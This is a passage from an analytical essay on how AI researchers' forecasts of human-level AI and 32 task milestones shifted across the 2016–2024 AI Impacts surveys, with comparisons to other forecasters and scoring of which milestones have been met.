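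Percentages would remove this difference, but Grace and colleagues do not publish the time remaining for each task in 2022 as numbers. Rethink Priorities lists the median 2016 answer for every task from respondents in the same fixed-probabilities format, and these answers can be used as the distance to each task. The table uses the shift in the calendar date, because measuring the change in time remaining would make near tasks seem to move a lot. Poker, for example, was three years away in 2016 and came 1.0 year closer, or 35% of its distance, although its calendar date moved later.

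| Field | Average distance in 2016 (years) | Shift as a share of that distance |
|---|---|---|
| Writing, answering questions and code | 12.0 | 15% |
| Music | 10.0 | 12% |
| Speech and translation | 10.5 | 10% |
| Robotics | 8.5 | 0% |
| Vision | 7.5 | −2% |
| Games | 6.9 | −5% |
| Mathematics, science and algorithms | 25.0 | −5% |
| All 32 tasks | 11.2 | 3% |
| HLMI | 40.0 | 28% |

Language and music still rank first when the changes are measured in percentages, so differences in how far away the tasks were forecast to be don't explain the pattern by field. Forecasts for mathematics and science moved later by the most years, but the field is level with games in percentages because its tasks were forecast to be so far away.

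The 2016 distances are an imperfect substitute because some forecasts had changed a good deal by 2022. They clearly understate the relative shift for the bestseller, which was forecast to be 30 years away in 2016 but much closer by 2022. Its shift is 16% of the 2016 distance, whereas AI Impacts reports that the time remaining fell by more than half between 2022 and 2023.

Comparing only tasks that started equally far away is another way to check the effect of distance. The median 2016 respondent put 15 of the 32 tasks exactly ten years away. Between 2022 and 2023, the six language tasks among them came 2.9 years closer, the two music tasks 2.5 and the other seven 0.7. Five of those seven are robot and game tasks, which came 1.4 years closer, about half as much as the language tasks. People tend to choose round numbers like ten, so respondents probably did not see all 15 tasks as equally distant,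 but the comparison avoids most of the problem that more distant forecasts have more room to move.

The gap between the shifts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and for tasks is also smaller in percentages than in years. In the combined forecasts, HLMI's 13-year shift was 34% of the time remaining in 2022. The order of the tasks in the published charts suggests that the average task was about eight years away that year, so its one-year shift was about 12%. If the true average was between six and nine years, the shift was between 11% and 17%. HLMI therefore moved about three times as far as the average task in percentages, compared with 13 times as far in years.

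By the same reasoning, the HLMI forecast changed as if respondents had decided that progress would be about 1.5 times as fast. An unchanged date would have been 37 years away in 2023, but respondents put it 24 years away. If they had applied the same factor to the tasks, the average task date would have moved about two and a half years earlier instead of one.

The gap is wider among respondents given fixed probabilities, whose task dates moved less. Their HLMI date shifted by 28%, compared with 3% for the average task. The writing group's 15% shift is closer to the HLMI figure. Among individual tasks, writing a bestseller is the clearest case of a larger percentage shift than HLMI's.

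### Whether researchers thought progress had sped up

The survey's question about the pace of progress in each respondent's own area is a more direct check. If ChatGPT had made researchers think their fields were moving faster, a larger share should have said in 2023 than in 2022 that progress was faster in the second half of their time in the area.

| Survey | Second half faster | First half faster |
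|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 67% | 10% |
| 2022 | 56% | 18% |
| 2023 | 60% | 17% |

The share of respondents who saw acceleration rose by four percentage points from 2022 to 2023. This is a small change, only about twice its standard error even if every respondent in both surveys had answered the question. The share didn't follow the forecasts over the longer period either. It was highest in 2016, when respondents forecast HLMI for 2061, and had fallen 11 points by 2022, when the forecast date was almost the same.

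This is weak evidence against a large change in perceived progress, because the question is coarse. Grace and colleagues report that the median respondent had worked in their area for five years, so "the second half" meant roughly the last two and a half, which for the 2022 respondents already included GPT-3. People who thought in 2022 that their field was accelerating could not report in 2023 that it was accelerating more. The question is also about the respondent's own area, and a robotics specialist could have been astonished by ChatGPT without seeing any change in robotics.

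Respondents also estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their area had covered while they worked in it, and Grace and colleagues extended each person's rate in a straight line to project when AI would reach human level. In 2023 the median projection was 19 years, compared with the 24 years respondents gave when asked directly about HLMI. Grace and colleagues don't report this projection for 2022, so it can't show whether researchers' view of progress in their own areas changed. But it suggests that the 2023 HLMI forecast was closer than the 2022 one to what their reported progress implied.

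### Three explanations

The shifts may reflect specific evidence from language models, a general change of mood about AI, or noise. All three could contribute, but each would produce a different pattern.

If researchers were responding to specific evidence, dates should have moved earlier for the tasks that language models had made easier and stayed the same for the rest. The averages by field, the comparison among tasks first forecast to be ten years away, and the count of 11 language tasks out of 12 all fit this pattern. The essay task doesn't fit well, unless the floor effect and doubts about quality kept its date from moving, and this explanation doesn't account for the robot race.

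The idea that forecasts moved most where progress had been seen also doesn't easily explain the change in HLMI forecasts. HLMI requires machines to do every task better than people, from folding laundry to proving new theorems, so its date should depend on the tasks that take longest to automate. If progress in language had made only language tasks easier, the forecast HLMI date should hardly have changed. One possible explanation is that ChatGPT showed a single system could attempt hundreds of tasks that nobody had built it for. That would matter a great deal for HLMI but very little for a milestone that a laboratory could reach with a single-purpose system.

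Forecasts for robotics and game-playing tasks didn't shorten beyond the time that had passed, which counts against a general change of mood as the explanation. Such a change should have shortened forecasts by a similar percentage in every field, because people who think AI as a whole is moving faster should expect progress on those tasks sooner too. The explanation works better if it is limited to abstract questions. Respondents may rely on their general impression of AI when a question is abstract, such as when machines will do everything, and on what they know about the technology when it is concrete. This would explain why the dates for HLMI and full automation of labor each moved earlier by about a third of the time remaining while the date for the theorem task, also decades away, didn't move. But the interval for the theorem task runs from 7.4 years further away to 7.2 years closer,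 so it doesn't rule out a real shift of several years.

The public debate about AI risk in 2023 could have affected researchers' mood without giving them new information about capabilities. AI Impacts' changes to the question order could have done the same, although it is hard to see why they would have affected forecasts for language tasks more than those for games.

If the shifts were only noise, they should be unrelated to field. The largest would be on the tasks whose respondents disagreed most or whose 2022 answers happened to be extreme, and a new survey would rank the tasks differently. Noise is a good explanation for the robot race, the virtual-world task and much of the order in the middle of the list, but a poor one for the difference between language and other tasks. It can't account for the HLMI shift (p = 0.0001).

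The published results don't show whether forecasts moved because of a general mood about AI or because of evidence about the breadth of its abilities, since both would produce a large shift for HLMI and small ones for tasks outside language. The anonymised answers might help, because respondents named the area they had worked in longest. If robotics researchers moved their HLMI forecasts earlier but left their forecasts for robot tasks unchanged, their general impression of AI must have changed for reasons outside their own field. That still wouldn't show whether the impression came from ChatGPT's range of abilities or from the attention it received.

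## What later surveys and other forecasters imply about the 2023 revision

In the next survey, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024, researchers again gave earlier dates for human-level AI. The HLMI date moved from 2047 to 2042 and the FAOL date from 2116 to 2098. The 2023 respondents therefore probably did not overreact to ChatGPT, and there is some reason to think they revised too little. Other groups that forecast AI progress in 2025 mostly expected it to be slower than it was. Almost all of this evidence concerns human-level AI, mathematics, coding and company revenue, so it helps little in judging the dates for laundry or racing robots.

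### Why the next revision should be unpredictable

A forecaster who makes full use of her information cannot know which way she will revise next. Suppose that in 2023 she gives a 40% chance that a task will be feasible by 2030. She may expect to say 60% a year later if progress goes well and 25% if it goes badly. The average of those two answers, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is, must be 40%, because if it were 50%, she would already have a reason to say 50%.

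The last revision should therefore not help anyone predict the next one. If forecasters who have just brought their dates forward usually bring them forward again, they undercorrected the first time. If they usually move part of the way back, they overcorrected. Two revisions in the same direction don't by themselves show undercorrection, because even a forecaster who does everything right will make them about half the time.

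The rule applies to the probability of reaching a milestone by a fixed year, but not quite to 50% dates, which drift later for as long as a milestone remains unmet. The 2023 respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. A single gamma curve through those two points has a nearly constant yearly chance, so fourteen more months without HLMI would have moved the 50% date about one year later, to 2048, if nobody had learned anything else. The date in the 2024 survey was five years earlier than 2047, but six years earlier than 2048.

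### The economists' version

Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko, economists who study expectations about inflation, put this idea in the form of a regression. If F₁ is the average forecast of some quantity x in one survey and F₂ is the average forecast in the next, they estimate

x − F₂ = α + β(F₂ − F₁) + ε

The left side is the error that remains after the revision, F₂ − F₁ is the revision, and ε is the part of the error that the revision doesn't predict.

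If β is zero, the revision doesn't help predict the remaining error. If β is positive, outcomes tend to lie further in the direction of the revision, which means forecasters revised too little. If it is negative, they revised too much. For example, suppose researchers move their forecast for a milestone from 2036 to 2030 and it becomes feasible in 2026. The revision is −6 years and the remaining error is −4, so with α at zero this milestone alone would imply a β of about 0.7.

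β can be positive even when everyone weighs the evidence sensibly. Suppose each person sees private, unreliable evidence about x and rightly gives it only partial weight. Averaging across many people cancels the errors in the evidence but not the partial weighting, so the average forecast covers only a share G of the distance from the old forecast to the truth. The revision is then G times that distance and the remaining error is 1 − G times it, so β is (1 − G)/G. For example, if G is one half, β is 1.

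AI Impacts publishes an average over hundreds or thousands of people, so the same thing could happen in its surveys. If the combined date moved too little, a reader could improve on it by moving it further in the same direction, but that would not show that the typical respondent had reasoned badly.

Nobody yet knows when HLMI will arrive, so we can't calculate the forecast error on the left side of the formula. We can use the next survey's revision instead. If the true date stays fixed and people keep closing the same share, G, of the gap between their forecast and that date, each revision should be 1 − G times the one before it.

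### The 2024 survey

AI Impacts published the results of the December 2024 survey in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian business site Portfolio reports that the organisers emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at the six venues used for the previous survey. They received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, compared with 15% in 2023. After removing people they had invited by mistake, they analysed 1,580 replies.

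| Forecast | 2016 to 2022 | 2022 to 2023 | 2023 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 50% date | 1 year earlier | 13 years earlier | 5 years earlier |
| FAOL, 50% date | 26 years later | 48 years earlier | 18 years earlier |

After 2022, the two forecasts moved earlier by similar proportions. For each, the shift in 2024 was about three-eighths the size of the shift in 2023. The time remaining was about a third shorter in 2023, and about a fifth shorter in 2024, than it would have been if the previous year's date had not changed. The two forecasts were still 56 years apart in 2024.

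The mix of respondents may have changed in a way that hides part of the shift. Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies have been publishing less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its sample. If those researchers expect human-level AI sooner than academics do, losing them would push the combined date later. There may also be a bias toward earlier dates, because surveys of AI researchers may include too many people who are optimistic about their field, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods. If that bias is constant, it would affect the dates but not the shifts between surveys. The loss of company researchers is more of a problem for comparisons because it has been getting worse over time.

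Portfolio gives the two dates for human-level AI but none for the 32 tasks, so it doesn't show which task forecasts moved again, which reversed, or whether forecasts for language tasks again moved more than those for robots and games. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, does report a date for one narrower task. The median respondent in December 2024 expected AI to solve a major unsolved mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054.

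That milestone is not one of the 32, so it has no shift to compare with the earlier ones. But its forecast date is 12 years later than the HLMI date from the same survey, even though a machine that can do every task better than people should be able to solve problems that people have not. The 2023 respondents had been similarly inconsistent in expecting AI researchers' jobs to be automated long after HLMI. Whatever led researchers to bring the general forecast forward had still not fully affected their forecasts for difficult, specific achievements.

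### What the second shift shows

The repeated shift is good evidence that the 2023 respondents were not overreacting to a year of publicity about chatbots. If they had been, respondents in December 2024, two years after OpenAI released ChatGPT, would probably have given a later date.

The next survey's HLMI date was five years earlier than the 2023 one, which is also evidence that the 2023 shift was not a sampling accident. If the 2023 date had been too early because of who happened to answer, the next survey should have partly reversed the shift. The size of the expected reversal depends on how much of the chance variation came from the 2023 sample. Judging by the total number of respondents, that was only about a fifth, because the 2023 sample was nearly four times as large as the 2022 one. If the 13-year shift had been due entirely to chance, the next date should therefore have been two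 or three years later, plus another year for the time that had passed.

The second shift could be partly due to chance. Among respondents given fixed probabilities, the margin of error on the previous HLMI shift was about five years either side. The 2024 sample was more than twice the size of the 2022 one, which would reduce the margin to a little under four years if the answers were as spread out as before. The five-year shift slightly exceeds that. The same scaling gives FAOL a margin of about 19 years, so its 18-year shift is within the margin. Adamczewski's rerun of the analysis also moved the 2023 FAOL date by six years, which is another reason not to rely on the FAOL shift.

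Undercorrection is harder to establish, because four surveys give only three revisions and two cases in which one revision follows another. The HLMI forecast moved one year earlier, then 13 years earlier, then five. Fitting a straight line to the two cases gives a slope of −0.7, which suggests overcorrection, because the larger revision came before the smaller one. If the line must pass through zero, so that no revision predicts no further revision, the slope is +0.5, which suggests undercorrection. Two cases are too few to give a meaningful margin of error for either slope. The surveys were also unevenly spaced, with about six years between the first two and little more than a year in each later interval.

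The forecasts for full automation of labor (FAOL) show no clearer pattern. They moved later between 2016 and 2022, reversed direction in 2023, and moved earlier again in the next survey.

A stronger conclusion would require strong assumptions, as the partial adjustment model shows. If each revision is three-eighths the size of the last, the 2023 respondents covered about 60% of the distance they eventually needed to go, and the HLMI date should settle at around 2039. But this calculation assumes that researchers could already have worked out in October 2023 everything they learned between the surveys. AI capabilities improved faster after early 2024, and Todd recalls that as late as the start of 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last. Respondents in December 2024 therefore had good reasons, which respondents in October 2023 did not have, to give an earlier date.

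How far later revisions count against the 2023 forecast depends on how much of the 2024 acceleration was foreseeable. If the acceleration was a surprise, the 2023 forecast could have been the best available at the time and still have needed revising. A sceptic could add that one acceleration can produce a long run of revisions in the same direction, none of them predictable.

The 32 tasks would make a better test, because each one provides its own pair of revisions. If the tasks whose dates moved earlier by the most in 2023, such as the bestseller and the Putnam competition, moved earlier again in 2024, while the tasks that had barely moved stayed where they were, that would look like undercorrection. Sampling error would make this pattern harder to find. Among respondents given fixed probabilities, the 2023 sample accounts for about 30% of the chance variation in a typical task's shift,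 so a shift that was pure noise would shrink by nearly a third in the next survey.

Analysts could avoid this problem by randomly dividing the 2023 respondents into two halves, then using one half to measure the shift from 2022 and the other to measure the shift to 2024. A chance error in one half would then affect only one of the two revisions. The first step needs only answers that AI Impacts has already published.

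The forecast dates for the bestseller and Putnam milestones moved earlier in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Judged by the 2023 forecasts, the 2022 respondents had revised the dates too little, although the shift from 2016 to 2022 is uncertain because the 2016 samples were small.

### Forecasters outside the series

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which collects forecasts from AI experts, members of the public and *superforecasters*, people with excellent records of predicting geopolitical events. Todd, who writes about AI and joined the panel in August 2025, has compared some of LEAP's forecasts, and several other forecasts, with what had happened by October 2026.

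| Who forecast | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most of the LEAP panel | 80% time horizon of 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 | About 8 months too late |
| Most of the LEAP panel | AI assists 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025 | 5.7% | Too low by almost a third |
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic earn $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | $100 billion a year by July | At least 5 months too late |
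| Todd | 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 | More than a year too late |
| Todd | 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 | More than a year too late |
| *AI 2027* | Largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026 | Anthropic earned about $65 billion | Too low by about 40% |

The 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person would need, that an AI system completes 80% of the time. The measure comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, LiveCodeBench Pro is a test of competitive programming, and *AI 2027* is a scenario by the AI Futures Project that describes an unusually fast route to superhuman AI. The revenue figures are annual rates.

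Todd's forecasts for FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro were higher than most other forecasters', so the typical panellist was less accurate than he was. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, that AI experts also underestimated it but by less, and that only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and then slightly. He estimates that what these leaders expected in six months took six to 18 months.

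This ranking fits what Portfolio reports about LEAP. The public expected less progress than the experts did in 71% of the panel's forecasts. For example, experts expected generative AI to assist with 18% of working hours in the United States in 2030, while the median member of the public expected 10%. The median expert expected much less progress than the heads of the leading laboratories did.

Todd's comparison somewhat exaggerates the pattern because he made it in October 2026, before forecasts for the end of that year had come due. A forecast that was too slow could already be shown wrong if AI had passed the mark, but one that was too fast could not. Only forecasts that had already come due, such as the one for work tasks at the end of 2025, could have been shown wrong in either direction. Todd acknowledges that his own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies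 by the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

The errors also have a common cause, the faster progress since 2024. A year and a half of faster progress than expected would make forecasts for mathematics, programming and revenue all look too slow at once, so half a dozen misses are closer to one observation than to six. But most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

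The first mistake he describes is almost exactly the undercorrection in the regression model. His forecasts in early 2025 often fell halfway between the older, slower trend and the newer, faster one, and AI then followed the faster one, so G, as used above, was about one half. He says he had corrected this by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. But a forecast halfway between two trends is reasonable when each seems equally likely to continue, and it will turn out too slow or too fast whichever one does. His second mistake is more clearly an error of reasoning. He had not fully appreciated that, on a steady exponential trend, a rise in a benchmark score from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%.

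Respondents in 2023 may have reasoned in a similar way. Someone who had seen years of gradual progress and then ChatGPT could well have given a date halfway between the dates that each suggested. AI Impacts did not ask people how they reached their dates, so this is a guess.

Another difference is that LEAP mostly asks for a score or a quantity on a given date, whereas the AI Impacts milestone survey asks when a leading laboratory could do something if it tried. Even within LEAP, the form of a question can change what an answer means. The panel's 23% figure for a "rapid" scenario is the share of panellists whom the average expert expects to say, in 2030, that this scenario is the closest match to reality. The figure can be misread as the chance of rapid progress by 2030, and a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the announcement of the panel, explains that the institute rewrote its report to make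 the distinction clear.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that in LEAP's 2025 survey a quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave only 30%. Even a 30% chance by 2040 is substantial next to the AI Impacts survey's date of about 2054. Researchers may have become more confident during 2025, or LEAP may have recruited more confident people, and comparing the two surveys cannot show which explanation is right. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved one of the problems, and Todd notes that formal validation could take several years.

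The forecasts that Todd scored overlap with the milestone survey mainly on mathematics and coding, where predicted dates had already moved earlier in the 2023 survey. None of them involves robots, games or creative writing. The 2023 respondents are unlikely to have been too optimistic about mathematics and coding, since better-informed people were still too cautious two years later.

### Forecasters who revise repeatedly

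The AI Futures Project regularly updates its forecasts. Largely the same few people make them each time, so a change cannot come from a new sample. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had become slightly earlier. They had also added ways of predicting when AI would automate coding, based on how much it already speeds up engineers and on company revenue.

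Their next revision was much larger. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that a *superhuman AI researcher* would probably arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this as the point at which a company would rather keep its AI systems and dismiss all its human researchers than employ the best people in the world without any AI. Before the update, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had the earliest forecast in the group, had put his median just before 2029. The group changed its forecast after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

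Two revisions in the same direction within three months are what we would expect if forecasters had updated too little the first time. The blogger thezvi argues in *Quickly, There's No Time* that many people who changed their forecasts after METR's estimate were "fixing their failure to update previously", since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how quickly their internal work was moving. If he is right, METR's figure added little new information and the revision was predictable months earlier.

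The forecasters could reasonably reply that a laboratory has an interest in how fast it appears to be moving, so an outside organisation's estimate is better evidence even if it confirms what the laboratory said. Waiting for that estimate would make a revision late but not irrational. thezvi himself worries that some people are now overreacting, and he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

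The group has also erred in the opposite direction. Todd cites the AI Futures Project's own estimate that events have moved at 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. The scenario described what its writers thought was the single most likely course of events. Their even-chance date would have been later, so the percentage overstates how overoptimistic they were. Even so, people who started from very early dates predicted slightly too much overall progress in the same period in which most of the LEAP panel predicted too little. The 2023 survey respondents, with HLMI 24 years away, had started much closer to the panel's end of the range.

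## Which milestones have since been met, and what that says about the revisions

AI could already do several of the 32 tasks when the October 2023 survey opened, but the survey's method could only produce future dates for them. The dates from the 2023 survey for text and code were therefore too late even after the revision, and the date for the Putnam competition almost certainly was too. The forecasts for robots and bestselling fiction are harder to judge because the dates from the 2023 survey have not arrived yet.

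Two people published verdicts on all 32 milestones in 2023. One was the Rethink Priorities analyst Levermore (2023), whose list of ten achieved tasks came up in the comparison by field. The other was the blogger Scott Alexander, who compared the 2016 and 2022 forecasts with what AI had done since in *Through a Glass Darkly*, using three judges' verdicts.

The table covers nine milestones whose forecasts moved in different ways. The 2016 and 2023 columns give the dates by which each milestone was forecast to have a 50% chance of being met, and the brackets show which way the date had moved since 2022. Grace and colleagues did not print the 2022 dates, so the 2022 column uses the median respondent's answer, which Alexander published.

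| Milestone | 2016 | 2022 (median answer) | 2023 | Best evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-school history essay | 2026.0 | 2025 | by 2028 (later) | Alexander counts it as done in 2023; Levermore thought GPT-4 good enough | Probably met |
| Simple Python code | 2024.6 | 2025 | by 2028 (earlier) | Alexander dates it to 2021 | Met |
| Putnam competition | 2050.2 | 2027 | 2030–2033 (earlier) | AI scored 94% on the harder FrontierMath problems by September 2026 | Probably met |
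| Publishable theorems | 2059.8 | 2037 | 2045 (probably later) | A solved Erdős problem; 722 OpenAI manuscripts | Arguable |
| New York Times bestseller | 2049.4 | 2032 | about 2030 (earlier) | Both scorers counted it as not done | Unmet in 2023 |
| 5 km race on two legs | 2028.2 | 2032 | 2030–2033 (earlier) | Both scorers counted it as not done | Unmet in 2023 |
| Fold laundry | 2022.0 | 2027 | by about 2030 (later) | Both scorers counted it as not done | Unmet in 2023 |
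| Assemble any LEGO set | 2024.8 | 2027 | 2030–2033 (later) | Both scorers counted it as not done | Unmet in 2023 |
| StarCraft from video | 2022.4 | 2025 | by 2028 (later) | AlphaStar outranked 99.8% of players in 2019, but not the very best | Arguable |

Milestones that were unmet in 2023 may have been met since. More than three years have passed, which is long enough for a robot task to have become feasible.

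The 2022 column is not directly comparable with the other two because it shows the median respondent's date, while they show a combined forecast. For the Putnam competition, the median respondent in 2022 gave 2027, while the combined forecast in 2023 was 2030 to 2033, even though the combined forecast had moved earlier over that year. The combined forecast includes respondents who were asked how likely a task was to be achieved by fixed years, who tend to give later dates, and it gives more weight to those who think a task is many decades away.

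### Why people disagree about the verdicts

Respondents forecast when a leading laboratory could do a task within a year if it chose to, but a scorer can only check whether somebody has done it. Levermore therefore allowed a year's delay, counting a task as feasible 5.5 years after the 2016 survey if anyone had publicly done it by February 2023, about 6.5 years after the survey. He acknowledges that this probably undercounts feasible tasks, because laboratories keep some results private and ignore some tasks.

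Angry Birds is the most likely example of a task that laboratories ignored. Levermore made a quick guess, in reply to a reader, that leading laboratories would have had a 40% to 50% chance of managing two out of Angry Birds, the 20-minute Atari task, laundry, and Go with the same amount of practice as human players, if they had tried the neglected tasks a year earlier.

Nobody officially decides when a milestone has been met, so each scorer makes their own list. Zhang and colleagues counted beating professional testers at all Atari games as achieved in 2020, but Levermore and Alexander both counted it as unmet three years later. All three agree on the status of the poker milestone.

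Loose wording causes many of the other disagreements. To meet the factoid milestone, a system must answer better than an expert, "having found the answers on the internet". Alexander's judges counted it as met in 2022, apparently because of ChatGPT, which could not search the web when OpenAI released it. Whether ChatGPT qualified depends on how strictly a judge applies the internet requirement.

The Python milestone has a similar problem. Its description supposes the system is "given only" a specification of a sorted list and some examples of sorting. Zach Stein-Perlman, one of the survey's organisers, initially thought AI had not met it, because the description requires the system to do the task in a particular way. A model such as OpenAI's Codex was trained on a great deal of published code, probably including the algorithm it is supposed to write. Levermore took "given" to mean the information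 in the request rather than in the training data, and Codex passes on that reading. His reading seems more natural, since the StarCraft milestone also specifies what the system is "given" and nobody takes that to limit its training.

The two scorers also disagreed about explaining game moves until Levermore changed his mind. He had played Scrabble with ChatGPT, which explained its moves well. He also asked it to imagine watching Agent57, DeepMind's Atari-playing system, and it gave a clear account of what the system might be doing. But ChatGPT had no access to Agent57's workings, so its account could have been wrong and still met the milestone, which only requires an explanation that "feels concise and complete to a layman".

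Scorers sometimes change a task when they shorten its description. Alexander's label for the laundry task is to fold "as well as the best humans", but the survey's standard is the median clothing store employee. His label for the fiction task is a novel that becomes a bestseller, while the survey's standard is one good enough to become a bestseller. Both labels describe harder tasks than the survey does, so a scorer using them would be too slow to count the milestones as met.

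### How the 2016 forecasts scored

Levermore used the median answers of 2016 respondents who were given fixed probabilities. He counted ten milestones as achieved, with a 90% range of 7 to 15, and estimated from the forecasts that the respondents had expected about nine.

He also calculated a *Brier score*, which is the average squared gap between the forecast probabilities and what happened:

B = (1/N) · Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

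Here pᵢ is the probability given to task i, and oᵢ is 1 if AI met it and 0 if not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The 2016 respondents scored 0.21. Levermore then recalculated the score as if they had expected everything to take longer or shorter than they really did:

| Change to every forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times later | 0.27 |
| 1.2 times later | 0.25 |
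| None | 0.21 |
| 1.2 times sooner | 0.24 |
| 1.5 times sooner | 0.29 |

He concluded that the respondents had been about right on the overall pace. That conclusion is reasonable, but the score says little about whether they knew which tasks would come first. Levermore rounded each forecast down to the nearest probability that the survey had asked about, so someone who gave 10% at three years and 50% at ten counted as saying 10% at 5.5 years. Sorting his table by these rounded probabilities gives:

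| Probability by 5.5 years | Tasks | Met by February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 |

About 70% of the total penalty comes from six tasks that AI met despite a rounded forecast of 10%. All six were forecast for 2026. They were writing Python code, transcribing speech, producing video from a new angle, explaining game moves and two kinds of question answering.

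Giving every task a 31% chance, the share of tasks that AI had actually met, would also have scored about 0.21. But no forecaster could have known that share in advance, and rounding the forecasts makes the respondents look worse than they were. Levermore tested how well the respondents had ordered the tasks by shuffling the forecasts among the tasks once, which gave a score of 0.31. The average score over every possible shuffle of the rounded forecasts would be about 0.27, so the respondents had some idea of the order, but less than his single shuffle suggests.

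The score also depends on a few debatable judgments about which milestones have been met. After readers objected, Levermore changed StarCraft from met to unmet and explaining game moves from unmet to met, which worsened the score from 0.19 to 0.21. If he had also counted the history essay as met, the score would have been 0.24, barely better than always saying 50%.

Alexander and Levermore reached the same verdict on 31 of the 32 tasks in the 2016 list, differing only on the essay. They had compared notes, so their agreement is weaker support than two independent scorings would be.

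By Alexander's count, the 2016 respondents' forecasts were too early on six milestones and too late on six. Angry Birds was the only task still unmet after the date by which they had given it a 90% chance. He was most impressed by the forecast for the essay, which the median respondent expected in 2023, the year he thinks AI managed it. But that median comes from one question format. Grace and colleagues published a combined date of 2026, which would mean AI managed the essay about three years earlier than forecast.

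### How the 2022 forecasts scored

Alexander was much harsher about the 2022 survey. He counted nine milestones that AI had met, all earlier than the median respondent had expected. AI met eight of them before the date by which respondents gave it even a 10% chance of doing so.

AI had done some of these tasks before the survey began. Pluribus beat top poker players in 2019, but the median respondent put the poker milestone in 2027. Alexander considered whether respondents had assumed that no task on the list had been done yet. To check, he looked at five milestones that he credits to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released within four months of the survey closing. The median respondents had put them about five, four, five, ten and nine years away.

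These five errors are slightly worse than he suggests. If OpenAI could release a system that did these tasks in November 2022, they were already feasible in the survey's sense that summer, and the correct answer was zero years. But the errors are this large only if the tasks are judged generously. One of the five appears to be learning to sort long lists, and Stein-Perlman strongly felt that language models should not count as achieving it.

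Alexander's verdicts also differ between the two tables in his essay. In his table for the 2016 forecasts, AI had made video from a new angle by 2021 and transcribed speech as well as people by 2022. His table for the 2022 forecasts lists both as unmet. Counting them as met would raise his total from nine to eleven, all met earlier than forecast.

He suggests that respondents pick a number of years that sounds right for an easy, medium or hard task, and give the same number whenever they are asked. If so, the forecast dates would have moved six years later between the surveys, which were six years apart. The median milestone's date moved three years later, halfway between that and no change. By this reasoning, the 2016 respondents did well partly because the medium tasks happened to be about as many years away as they had guessed.

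The order in which the 2022 respondents expected AI to manage the tasks had a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 with the order in which it did. That figure is imprecise because so few tasks had been achieved, but it fits the weak ordering in Levermore's results.

Neither scoring covers the 2023 survey, which took place after both. Their results still apply to it, because a task that AI had done by mid-2023 was already feasible when the survey opened that October.

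### Publishable theorems

The forecast for the theorem milestone most needs explaining, because its date was still 2045 in the 2023 survey and had probably moved slightly later. A system must "routinely and autonomously prove mathematical theorems" that top journals would publish today, "including generating the theorems to prove". It therefore has to choose its own theorems and prove them regularly, without help, and to a publishable standard.

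AI has met the quality requirement at least once, and probably more often. In 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro solved problem 1196 on the list of questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Jared Lichtman, who had proved a well-known Erdős conjecture about the same kind of number sets in his doctorate after four years of work, described the model's proof as one from "The Book", the imaginary volume in which Erdős said God keeps the most elegant proofs. His praise is a kind of independent check, though not the same as acceptance by a journal.

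But Erdős posed the problem, so solving it is not evidence that the model could find a good question. One proof also doesn't show that the model can produce such proofs routinely.

OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, is better evidence of how routinely AI can do this. It contains 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many come with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI says that the results without such proofs could contain errors. According to The Next Web, they include a result about where the Riemann zeta function can equal zero and a proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture.

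If Lean accepts a proof, the conclusion follows from the assumptions, whoever wrote the proof. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim, since a slightly wrong definition can turn a hard theorem into an easy one. Lean also can't judge whether a result is new or important enough for a leading journal. Mathematicians have had only a day to read the manuscripts, so for now only OpenAI vouches for the results without Lean proofs. OpenAI's earlier Millennium Prize claim has not yet been validated either.

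The strongest objection to counting the milestone as met is that the model may not have chosen the theorems itself. The Riemann and Hodge results extend famous lines of research that mathematicians already considered worth pursuing. If people chose the problems or picked the best of many attempts, the model did not work autonomously in the survey's sense. A sceptic could also say that a collection selected for release shows the model's best results rather than its typical ones.

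But the survey question is only whether a leading laboratory could build such a system within a year. Anyone who accepts that the model can prove hundreds of publishable results, but denies that the milestone has been met, has to argue that getting it to propose its own theorems would take more than a year. That seems less likely than not, although producing many proofs does not show that the model would pose good questions. The fairest verdict for now is "arguable", which could change to "met" if mathematicians confirm a substantial share of the manuscripts.

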